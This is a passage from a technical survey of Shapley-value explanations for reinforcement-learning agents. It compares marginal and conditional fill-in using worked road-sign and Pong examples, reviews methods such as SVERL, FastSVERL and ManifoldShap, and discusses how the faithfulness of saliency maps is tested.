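$$\phi_{\text{dir}} = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{1+a}{2} - \tfrac12\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[1 - \tfrac{1+b}{2}\Big] = \frac{1+a-b}{4}$$

$$\phi_{\text{dist}} = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{1+b}{2} - \tfrac12\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[1 - \tfrac{1+a}{2}\Big] = \frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

The two values always add up to 1/2, as efficiency requires, but the split depends entirely on signs the car never encounters. Conditional fill-in gives each feature ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, whatever a and b are.

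| Car | Marginal: direction, distance | Conditional: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the direction (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Reads only the distance (a = 0, b = 1) | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Turns right if either clue suggests it (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Turns right only if both clues suggest it (a = 0, b = 0) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Marginal fill-in distinguishes the first two cars but conditional fill-in does not, and neither distinguishes the last two. In the third car, direction adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the fourth, it adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so the average is the same for both cars. Changing one feature at a time did distinguish them, since it gave two zeros for the third car and two ones for the fourth.

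"Marginal" can also refer to a slightly different method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that draws each hidden feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the hidden features. With no features known, all four signs are then equally likely and the starting probability is (1 + a + b)/4. Each feature scores 0.125 for the third car and 0.375 for the fourth, so this version does separate the two cars, but it relies even more on the missing signs.

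The results also depend on which output is divided among the features. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) use Shapley values to explain an agent's performance. In their later version of the road-sign example, turning left or right at the first junction leads to the destination by routes of the same length, so direction and distance contribute nothing to the car's return there, although they share the credit for the right turn.

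### The case for marginal fill-in

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the best argument for marginal fill-in. It distinguishes a real feature from the copy of it that enters the model. The distance painted on a road sign is a real feature, and the copy of that number in a car's computer is an input. On the road, a sign's arrow and distance are correlated because both depend on the car's location. But an engineer could overwrite the distance in the computer without changing the arrow, and the car's response would show what that input does.

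In the notation of causal inference, do(X_C = x_C) means that someone sets the inputs in C to the values x_C. Setting them by hand provides no information about the other inputs, which therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_C,\, X_{\bar C})]$$

The right-hand side is marginal fill-in. This argument doesn't require a causal graph of the road, because its only causal claim is that a model's inputs determine its output.

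Conditional fill-in works differently because the known value of one feature changes the values filled in for the others. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two bits that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. When both bits are 1, conditional fill-in gives the second bit a score of 0.25, although the model never uses it. Marginal fill-in gives it zero. The same applies to the car that reads only the direction.

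This doesn't violate the nullity axiom, because the axiom applies to the characteristic function, and in the conditional game the second bit changes that function's value by revealing the first bit. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axiom for the model itself. Their *Dummy* axiom requires a feature to score zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. Marginal fill-in satisfies this axiom, but conditional fill-in does not.

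They point out that this could seriously mislead a fairness audit, since a model that doesn't use a forbidden feature could still appear to depend on it. They also trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. It used only three of the ten features, but conditional fill-in gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the size of this effect. Take a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features each have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of the first feature is

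$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Big(x_1 - \frac{\rho\,x_2}{2}\Big) + \frac{\rho\,\beta_2\,x_1}{2}$$

If the model ignores this feature, β₁ is 0 but the score is still ρβ₂x₁/2.

Rozenfeld argues that conditional fill-in treats correlation as causation. He shows that, with two features, its scores are the average of those obtained by assuming that the first feature determines the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. For the road sign, all 0.5 of the credit goes to direction under the first assumption and to distance under the second, so each averages 0.25. Both assumptions are false, because neither part of the sign causes the other.

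This objection is decisive only if the scores are meant to describe causes. Someone who wants to know how the direction helps predict the car's next turn can use a correlation without making a causal claim.

Kumar and colleagues show that conditional scores also change when a copy of an existing feature is added, even if the model behaves the same. Suppose the sign at the first junction is also green and the one at the second is blue. Colour now reveals the turn as well, so each of the three features gets 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Direction's score has dropped by a third, although the car drives the same way. With marginal fill-in, a colour that the car ignores scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

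This matters a lot for images. If a sign has an arrow covering 60 pixels and a number covering 20, and any one of these pixels is enough to identify it, conditional fill-in gives the arrow three-quarters of the credit. The map would then mostly show the size of each part of the sign.

### The case for conditional fill-in

Frye and colleagues question whether "what the model uses" has a clear meaning when features are correlated. On the car's route, the arrow points right exactly when the distance is 10. A programmer could replace every test of the arrow in the car's code with a test of the distance without changing how the car drives. Many formulas therefore describe the same behaviour. Marginal fill-in gives them different explanations, while conditional fill-in gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on all real data.

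Conditional scores can be useful in an audit. When Frye and colleagues adjusted an income-prediction network until its marginal score for sex fell to zero, its conditional scores stayed similar to those of the original. If the network uses other features as a proxy for sex, a conditional score can show that its predictions still carry this information. Kumar and colleagues give redlining as the classic example of such a proxy.

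Frye and colleagues also show that, for a very accurate model, a feature's conditional score reflects how much the feature helps to predict the outcome. This is because, in the ideal case, v(C) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in C. They tested this with a model that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains matched the original model's conditional scores but not its marginal scores.

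Beechey and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents. They prove that conditional fill-in predicts the policy from the known features with the smallest possible average squared error over the states the agent visits. Its prediction is the one an observer would make if they knew how the agent usually behaves but saw only part of the state.

Their first of two objections to marginal fill-in is that a policy's output in an undefined state can't be interpreted. This is hard to answer in the road sign example, because the split depends entirely on a and b, and nothing in the car's training or driving determines them. Rozenfeld replies that poor extrapolation is a practical problem that researchers can often reduce, while conditional fill-in is flawed in principle. But poor extrapolation can still make a score worthless for a particular agent.

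The second, weaker objection is that a guarantee of zero for unused features has little value, because neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly. But a feature that the network barely uses still gets a marginal score close to zero. If changing the feature never moves the output by more than 0.01, its marginal score cannot exceed 0.01, because the score is an average of such movements. Its conditional score, however, can be as large as that of the feature the network relies on.

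### When every sign exists

The two objections to each method are easier to separate if the example has no impossible states. Suppose the car's routes include all four signs. The two usual signs make up 49% of its visits each, and (right, 2) and (left, 10) make up 1% each. The car reads only the direction, so it turns right at (right, 2) and left at (left, 10), and we can observe both turns.

Marginal fill-in still gives direction an importance of 0.5 and distance 0. Every mixture is now a real sign, so marginal fill-in can no longer be criticised for relying on undefined behaviour. Conditional fill-in gives direction 0.26 and distance 0.24. For a car that reads only the distance, the two conditional scores are swapped.

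The conditional scores therefore barely distinguish two cars that turn in opposite directions at the rare signs. The calculation uses the exact frequencies, so estimation error doesn't explain this. Distance does predict the turn 98% of the time, but the result shows that conditional scores are a poor guide to what a policy reads, even when every state is valid. They approach the marginal scores only as the correlation weakens, and match them when all four signs are equally common.

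### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is right in general. They call marginal fill-in "true to the model" because it describes one particular model, and conditional fill-in "true to the data" because it also reflects how features are related in the world. They support each method with an experiment.

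In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones.

The test strongly favours marginal fill-in by design. In a linear model, the marginal score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. This is exactly how much the output changes when someone replaces the feature with its average. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that real applicants would benefit, because people who change one thing about their finances usually change others too.

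The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it assigned some importance to genes that the lasso had not used.

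However, an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, achieved much the same results with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. For scientific discovery, changing the model may therefore be better than changing the explanation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, recommending marginal fill-in for explaining a model and conditional fill-in for explaining the larger system around it.

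This division is helpful, but agents complicate it because the states used to explain them come partly from their own actions, whereas the data used to explain a loan model come from the world. If a Pong agent starts following the ball more closely, the correlation between the ball and the agent's paddle rises, and the conditional scores can change even if the agent's response to each screen stays the same. For an agent, an explanation that is "true to the data" therefore reflects the behavior of one policy in one environment.

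### Attempts at a compromise

Several researchers have tried to combine the two methods, examining the model as one does and using realistic states as the other does. The road sign example is a useful test of whether they succeed.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes Joint Baseline Shapley, which fills in hidden features from a single comparison state and multiplies the model's output by the probability of the resulting input. Missing signs have zero probability, so a and b drop out of the calculation. With (left, 2) as the comparison state, direction and distance get 0.25 each.

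Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this method explains the product of the model's output and the input's probability, not the output itself. In their example, as x₁ increases, the output rises at the same rate as the input's probability falls. The two effects cancel, so x₁ scores zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

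Their own method, ManifoldShap, creates the same mixtures as marginal fill-in but discards any that fall outside a chosen set Z of realistic inputs:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C),\; X \in Z]$$

If Z contains only the two signs on the original route, this again gives 0.25 each for direction and distance. If the car also meets the two rare signs and Z includes them, a car that reads only the direction gets 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance. This is what a compromise should do, because it detects what the policy reads wherever real states make that possible. But the result can change depending on whether a sign seen on 1% of visits counts as realistic. In practice a trained classifier decides this, so the explanation could depend on the classifier's cutoff.

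When a known rule determines a hidden feature from the visible ones, *RelShap* (2026) fills in the value given by the rule. Otherwise, it uses marginal fill-in. In its worked example, the first feature determines the second, but the second does not determine the first. Half of the second feature's marginal score then moves to the first, even if the model ignores the first.

Suppose a program can use the arrow's direction to work out the distance, but not the reverse. Direction then gets (2 − b)/4 and distance gets b/4, so the scores still depend on b, the response to a missing sign. If a car reads only the direction, the scores are correctly 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance. But if it reads only the distance, both scores are 0.25.

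*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) takes another approach. It drops the symmetry axiom and, as Kumar and colleagues explain, counts only some of the orders in which features can be added, such as those that put causes before their effects. Direction and distance do not cause each other, so this doesn't help unless the car's location is also made a feature. Location would then come first and get all the credit, leaving none for either part of the sign, even though the car can see only the sign.

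None of these methods can use the original car's visits to two signs to identify what the car reads, because those visits do not contain that information.

### Which version a score uses

Papers from 2026 still disagree about which fill-in method is standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use marginal fill-in by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional fill-in as the standard. The confusion comes partly from SHAP, the approach that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. According to Janzing and colleagues, its inventors defined it with conditional fill-in but approximated this with marginal fill-in because it was easier to calculate.

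The names are confusing too. Many papers call marginal fill-in "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional fill-in "observational" or "on-manifold". *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with both versions, using the scores to weight each feature during learning. Its formulas match the usual names, but its abstract swaps "on-manifold" and "off-manifold".

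In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the characteristic function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and they recommend reporting assumptions along with the scores. For an agent, that should include which policy produced the visited states.

### Will it fail, or can we foresee its action?

An engineer might ask whether an agent will fail if a correlation breaks. Marginal fill-in comes closer to answering this, because it tests how the policy responds when features are no longer correlated. If signs like (right, 2) could appear on a new route, the car's response to them matters, even though they never appeared in training.

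Conditional scores can hide an agent's reliance on the wrong feature. Suppose a Pong agent's output depends only on the height of the opponent's paddle, which has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's height. If the output is linear and both heights are equally far from their averages, Rozenfeld's formula gives the ball 49.8% of the credit and the paddle 50.2%. A viewer would conclude that the agent uses the ball's height. Marginal fill-in gives the paddle all the credit, which correctly suggests that the agent will play badly if the paddle stops following the ball.

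Even so, a marginal score only shows that the policy depends on a feature, and the engineer also needs to know what the policy does when the clues conflict. A car that needs either clue and a car that needs both have the same marginal scores, but they turn in opposite directions where the sign is missing. Reporting a and b separately would be more useful than averaging them into a score.

A safety operator might instead want to know which observations are enough to predict the agent's next action. Conditional fill-in is the right method for this while the agent stays in familiar conditions. An operator who sees only the distance can predict the car's turn perfectly, whether or not the policy reads the distance.

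Here too, the characteristic function is more informative than the Shapley values. At the original road sign, each feature scores 0.25, and either one alone raises the probability of a right turn from 50% to 100%. Two independent features could also score 0.25 each if either one alone raised the probability only to 75%. The operator could rely on a single feature in the first case but would need both in the second.

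## Replacing hidden features with values that could occur

Conditional fill-in avoids impossible inputs because it runs the policy only on states that the agent visits. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A Shapley value requires an average over matching states for every subset of the features, and even a small game can have billions of states. To deal with this, some researchers train a separate network to estimate the averages, and others train the agent itself to play with some of its inputs hidden.

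### SVERL's average and why it uses one

Beechey and colleagues' method, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), uses conditional fill-in, so it averages the policy over the visited states that share the known features C. In the formulas below, π̃(C) denotes this average.

An observer who sees only C must give the same guess for all states that look the same. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the policy's probabilities over those states. If two equally common states look the same and the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, that guess is 0.7.

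The result depends on using squared error. With absolute error, the best guess would be the median, which can be very different from the mean. For three equally common states with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.67 and the median is 1.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL can explain three things about an agent. *Behaviour* is the probability that it takes an action. An *outcome* is the return it actually gets. A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

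To explain an outcome, SVERL has the agent follow the averaged policy for the known features whenever it is in state s, and its normal policy in every other state. Any change in the return must then come from hiding the other features in s. To explain a prediction, SVERL keeps the normal policy everywhere and averages the estimated return over the states that match the known features.

The self-driving car with two road signs shows the difference. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. Both turns are equally good at the first junction. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

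| Target | First sign: hidden, shown | Credit per feature | Second sign: hidden, shown | Credit per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5, 1 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 8, 8 | 0 | 4, 9 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | 8.5, 8 | −0.25 | 8.5, 9 | 0.25 |

The first sign affects how the car turns but doesn't change its return. The sign still lowers the estimated return, because an observer can infer from it that the car has further to go.

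A feature can affect an agent's outcomes without helping to predict them. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent. Every game is a draw, so no square helps to predict the result and all the prediction scores are zero. But if the opponent has two in a row, the player must see those squares to avoid losing, so those squares get the highest outcome scores. Several earlier studies calculated Shapley values for an agent's value estimate. Beechey and colleagues argue that those values explain the agent's predictions and that it is a mistake to read them as explanations of its behaviour.

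SVERL's scores are also hard to turn into a general ranking of features. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average contribution to the probability of any action, over all the states the agent visits, is zero. For example, direction adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first sign and subtracts 0.25 at the second. Averaging the absolute scores avoids this cancellation, but the result no longer shows whether a feature made an action more or less likely.

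### Learning the averages with FastSVERL

An exact explanation requires an average over the state space for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, so the computation grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states. Beechey and colleagues' largest exact example is a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states, which gives a product of roughly 11 billion.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with two neural networks. They call this method FastSVERL.

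The first network learns the characteristic function. During training, a program picks a visited state s, an action a and a random subset C, and replaces the features outside C with a value that never occurs in the game. The network then tries to predict the policy's probability for the complete state:

$$\mathcal L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(s, a \mid C;\beta))^2\big]$$

The model cannot always predict correctly, since different states can look the same once some features are hidden. Its best prediction is the average over those states, which is the value SVERL needs. The policy itself never receives a masked state, so the agent doesn't have to handle masked states.

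The second network learns the Shapley values. It takes a complete state and an action, and gives one score φ̂ᵢ per feature. Its training makes the scores of the features in C add up to the change that those features cause:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tilde\pi(C) - \tilde\pi(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The program samples very small and very large subsets most often, with weights chosen so that the ideal solution is the Shapley values. It then divides any remaining difference equally among the features so that their values add up to the correct total. After training, the second network can explain a new state in a single run.

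Outcomes are harder to approximate because the exact method would have to solve a separate reinforcement-learning problem for every combination of state and subset of features. FastSVERL instead trains a single value network that takes the state to explain and the subset as extra inputs.

### How accurate FastSVERL is

Beechey and Şimşek measured the errors on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared errors for the behaviour averages, the outcome averages and the outcome Shapley values were all below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so the scores could still be imprecise. Errors in the first network also made the later networks less accurate.

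They then trained the networks on versions with 24 to 36 features. The largest has at least 280 billion states, and an exact explanation would take about 2 × 10²² steps. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. Training converged, but this does not show that the scores were correct, because a low loss in the second network means only that it agrees with the first.

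One explanation from the largest game does look sensible. The agent had made four guesses, and the last three were enough to work out which letters the code contained. Those three guesses got most of the credit for the agent's next move. Almost none went to the empty rows or to the first guess, which by then added no information.

FastSVERL needs states from the policy it explains, and collecting them can be expensive. The alternative is to reuse records from earlier in training, when the agent followed a different policy π_t. Beechey and Şimşek weight each recorded state's loss ℓ(s_t) by how much more likely the current policy is to take the recorded action:

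$$\mathcal L \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\;\ell(s_t)\right]$$

In the small Mastermind game, this reduced the error compared with unweighted records, but fresh data from the current policy did better still.

It is unclear why the weights help. The problem is that the two policies visit states with different frequencies, and a full correction would weight each state by how much more often the current policy visits it than the old one did. But the loss depends on the state and not on the recorded action, and the weights average to 1 in every state, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action the current one takes. On average, therefore, they don't change how much each state counts.

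Beechey and Şimşek also trained the second network without the first. In place of each average, they used the policy's output for one randomly chosen visited state that matched the known features. The individual values were noisy, but the noise averaged out over training. This halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact averages. It requires matching states, which are easy to find in a game with 53 states and much harder to find in one with billions.

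### Conditional scores in larger systems

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses SVERL's conditional formula for agents that play Atari games from pixels. It compresses each screen into 16 numbers, scores them, and trains simple models such as decision trees to copy the agent.

The copies often play well. In Ms. Pac-Man, decision trees scored almost the same as the agents trained with DQN and PPO. In Road Runner, they scored 98.9% as much as the DQN agent and 102.7% as much as the PPO agent. They did worse in Lunar Lander, with 45.6% of the DQN agent's score and 81.8% of the PPO agent's.

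These results don't test the Shapley values, because ReShap trains the copies on the agent's states and actions and uses the scores only to describe which features matter. Three other details limit what the scores can show:

- The 16 numbers have no clear meaning, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score for number 13 doesn't point to a ghost or a pellet. In Lunar Lander, the features are physical quantities, and vertical speed had the highest score for all three agents.
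- For an agent that always picks one action per state, the formula averages the actions themselves. In a game with 18 numbered actions, the average of actions 4 and 12 is action 8, which may have nothing to do with either. SVERL avoids this by averaging probabilities.
- The formula is conditional, but the published algorithm simply calls "SHAP". Beechey and colleagues describe SHAP as a software package that uses marginal fill-in, so readers should check which version produced the scores.

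Li and colleagues provide a direct comparison of the two kinds of fill-in, although they use the scores to train agents. Their agent chooses an action by comparing its current state s with stored states s_j. The similarity is

$$\kappa(s, s_j) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\Big)$$

where the weight w_i is based on feature i's Shapley value for the agent's value estimate. Differences in a high-scoring feature therefore matter more.

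In one task, the agent must swing up a pendulum. It observes the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle, plus the pendulum's speed. Conditional fill-in keeps the cosine and sine consistent, but marginal fill-in can combine a cosine of 1 from one moment with a sine of 1 from another. No angle can produce that pair, since the squares of the two must add up to 1.

| Task | Return, marginal | Return, conditional | Training time, marginal | Training time, conditional |
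|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −139.8 ± 26.0 | −141.9 ± 26.8 | 610 s | 743 s |
| Two-legged walker | 279.2 ± 6.7 | 275.7 ± 13.4 | 1,265 s | 1,480 s |
| Four-legged "ant" | about 950–980 | about 950–980 | 508 s | 876 s |

Training with conditional fill-in took 17% to 72% longer and did not improve the return. On the pendulum, both versions did far better than an agent with equal weights, which averaged −693, so the scores contained useful information.

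With marginal fill-in, a single feature often dominated the scores, while conditional fill-in spread the credit more evenly, as we would expect when features are correlated. However, the two versions used separately trained agents, so the scores describe different policies. We also can't infer from similar returns which scores are more accurate, because an agent can learn well from weights that are only roughly right.

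### Hiding colours from a Connect Four agent

Wäldchen and colleagues trained an agent to play Connect Four with missing information. In this game, two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own pieces wins. The agent's input has three layers, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, the program deletes the piece from its colour layer. The layer for empty squares still shows that the square is occupied, so the agent can always find a legal move.

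They trained three agents through self-play. The first always saw every colour. The second had a random share of the colours hidden each turn, from none to half, and the third had anywhere from none to all of them hidden. Each agent then played 1,000 games with full information against a search program at each of three strengths, set by how many games the program could simulate.

| Colours hidden in training | Win rate, 500 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 2,000 simulations | Optimal moves found (of 41) |
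|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.936 | 0.910 | 39 |
| Up to half | 0.793 | 0.660 | 0.497 | 39 |
| Up to all | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 29 |

Training with hidden colours made the agents considerably weaker, even when they could see the whole board. The last column comes from a single game between two perfect players. The first two agents have the same value in that column, but their win rates against the middle opponent differ by 28 percentage points, so one game is a poor measure of whether two agents play alike.

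The benefit is that the agent's own network can serve as the characteristic function. To find out what the agent would do given only some of the colours, a program hides the rest and runs the network. Wäldchen and colleagues estimated Shapley values by revealing the colours in random orders. They needed about 26,500 samples to be 99% sure that a score was within 0.01 of the true value.

The scores were tested on 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The three pieces that the move turned into a line of four should be the most important. The best version of the Shapley scores ranked at least two of these pieces in the top three on at least 75% of the boards.

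This version used only orders in which at least half of the colours were visible before the piece being scored. Including orders with fewer visible colours made the results worse, even for the agent trained with up to all colours hidden. With more than half hidden, that agent's choices were essentially random in many positions. It had seen such inputs in training, but the reward gave it little reason to prefer any particular move when it could barely see the game. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training the agent to estimate the value of each move instead, because the value stays well defined even with no information, when a sensible estimate is an even chance of winning.

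Beechey and colleagues object that leaving out the low-information orders breaks the Shapley axioms. A piece's importance may appear only once enough other pieces are hidden. For example, if either of two pieces is enough to reveal the right move, each gets credit only when it comes before the other. This happens in half of all orders but in only about a quarter of those that Wäldchen and colleagues kept.

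FastSVERL avoids the problem of random choices because its first network has a definite target for every mask, the average of the policy over matching states. FastSVERL estimates what an observer with partial information would expect the normal agent to do, whereas the Connect Four network gives the moves an agent with partial information actually makes.

### A tournament between saliency methods

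Wäldchen and colleagues also compared saliency methods by playing them against each other. On each turn, a method explained the move that the agent would make with full information. The agent then saw only the half of the colours that the method had scored highest, and chose the move to play. All the methods used the agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden, so it always received the kind of input it was trained on. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win.

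Three methods shared first place:

- DeepShap, a fast approximation of Shapley values.
- Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method.
- A search for a small set of colours that preserves the probability of the agent's move.

Plain gradients and two forms of relevance propagation ranked next. SmoothGrad did worst, possibly because it adds noise that doesn't correspond to any real board. The comparison did not include the sampled Shapley values.

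A method does well in this tournament if the pieces it reveals are enough to find a good move, even if they weren't the agent's reason for the original move. The search method tied for first place, but on the winning positions it often chose pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason. It found the three correct pieces less reliably than the sampled Shapley values did. DeepShap, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and one of the relevance methods found them more reliably, despite weaker theoretical support.

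### When the visible features give the answer away

Conditional fill-in can replace a hidden feature only with values that fit the visible ones. In Greydanus and colleagues' frames, the Pong ball is two pixels tall. If a program hides one of these pixels, the other still shows where the ball is, so the hidden pixel has its original value in every matching screen. Hiding either pixel alone therefore changes nothing, and each scores zero. Wäldchen and colleagues hid the colours of Connect Four pieces partly because a hidden pixel can usually be guessed from its neighbours, while the colours of neighbouring pieces are only weakly related.

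Shapley values divide the credit among all the pixels that show the ball, so each pixel gets only a small share. Each pixel comes first in some of the orders, so the values don't all become zero.

In Pong, conditional fill-in would put the ball back at almost the same height even if the whole ball were hidden in every frame, because the height of the opponent's paddle has a 99.6% correlation with the ball's. Hiding the ball would then barely change the action, even for an agent that looks only at the ball.

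### Rare states and continuous readings

An average over matching states is imprecise when few states match. If ten recorded states match and the agent turns right in about half of them, the estimated probability of turning right has a standard error of about 0.16.

Continuous features make this much worse. Suppose a robot has n sensors with readings so precise that no value ever occurs twice in its records. Any single reading then identifies the state, so the only match is the state itself. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score:

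$$\phi_i = \frac{\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\pi(\varnothing)}{n}$$

The map is uniform whatever the policy does. To avoid this, a program has to treat similar readings as matches, and the scores then depend on how it defines "similar". Beechey and Şimşek point out that stored experience covers high-dimensional state spaces only sparsely.

A network like FastSVERL's can generalise from similar states, but its training weights each state by how often the agent visits it. If a state accounts for 1% of visits and the network's estimate there is wrong by 1, the largest possible error for a probability, the average loss rises by only 0.01. People want explanations for states such as near-collisions, which may be much rarer than that.

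### Generating the hidden features

Another option is to train a generative model that produces plausible values for the hidden features. Beechey and colleagues suggest adapting Frye and colleagues' method and training the model on the agent's stored experience. The model would provide as many matches as needed, including for states the agent has visited only once.

The policy would then run on generated states, so its inputs can again be invalid. Wäldchen and colleagues warn that if the model gets the conditional distribution wrong, most of its samples may be unrealistic. A generative model of Pong could leave out the ball and still get nearly every pixel right, since the ball covers about 2 of the 6,400 pixels in Greydanus and colleagues' frames. The saliency map would then include the agent's response to mid-rally frames with no ball.

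FastSVERL's first network never generates a state, so it can't make this error. Its mistakes are wrong averages, which are harder to spot than a generative model's mistakes because there are no samples to check against the rules of the game.

### Explaining a different agent

Training with hidden inputs produces a different and sometimes weaker agent, so it suits developers who are willing to deploy that agent. FastSVERL suits an existing agent better because it leaves the policy unchanged.

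*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. During training, the model learns to restore random tokens (words or parts of words) that have been replaced with a mask symbol. The share of masked tokens ranges from none to all. A researcher can later measure how much a token affects the output by replacing it with the same symbol, which the model was trained to handle.

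Masking suits this model's task better than it suits Connect Four. The model is trained to restore hidden text, so however many tokens are missing, the correct output is the probability of each possible word given the visible ones. The Connect Four agent's reward did not define a correct output for a board with almost no colours visible.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with masks on the score.

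## Scoring the faithfulness of a map

A blur, a black patch and the different kinds of Shapley fill-in can each give a different map of the same decision. To choose between them, researchers need to measure *faithfulness*, which is how well an attribution reflects what the agent's output depends on. Nobody has independent knowledge of what a complex network's output depends on, so the tests are indirect, and several have the same flaws as the maps.

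### Faithful, plausible and useful

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how reasonable a map looks to a person. If a Pong agent watches only the opponent's paddle, a faithful map would highlight that paddle and not the ball, and most viewers would think the map was wrong. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe the opposite case in medical imaging, where a map can highlight a lesion convincingly even though altering that part of the scan barely changes the classifier's output.

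Puri and colleagues' expert-marked chess puzzles measure how well a map agrees with strong players, and their puzzle-solving test measures how useful the map is. A faithful map could do badly on both if Stockfish chose a good move for a reason no human would think of.

### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs no human judgement:

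1. Draw a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

One test replaces the network's weights with random values. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. A second test compares the map with one from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

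Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on image classifiers. Maps from plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the image features in a convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model.

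The tests also showed that visual inspection is a poor way to judge maps. With some methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer correlated with the original ones. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong features.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, drew gradient maps for agents that played Breakout and Seaquest and found guided backpropagation the clearest and most stable method. They concluded that Adebayo and colleagues' edge-detector criticism does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning. But they judged the maps by eye, and the experiments they list don't include randomising the weights.

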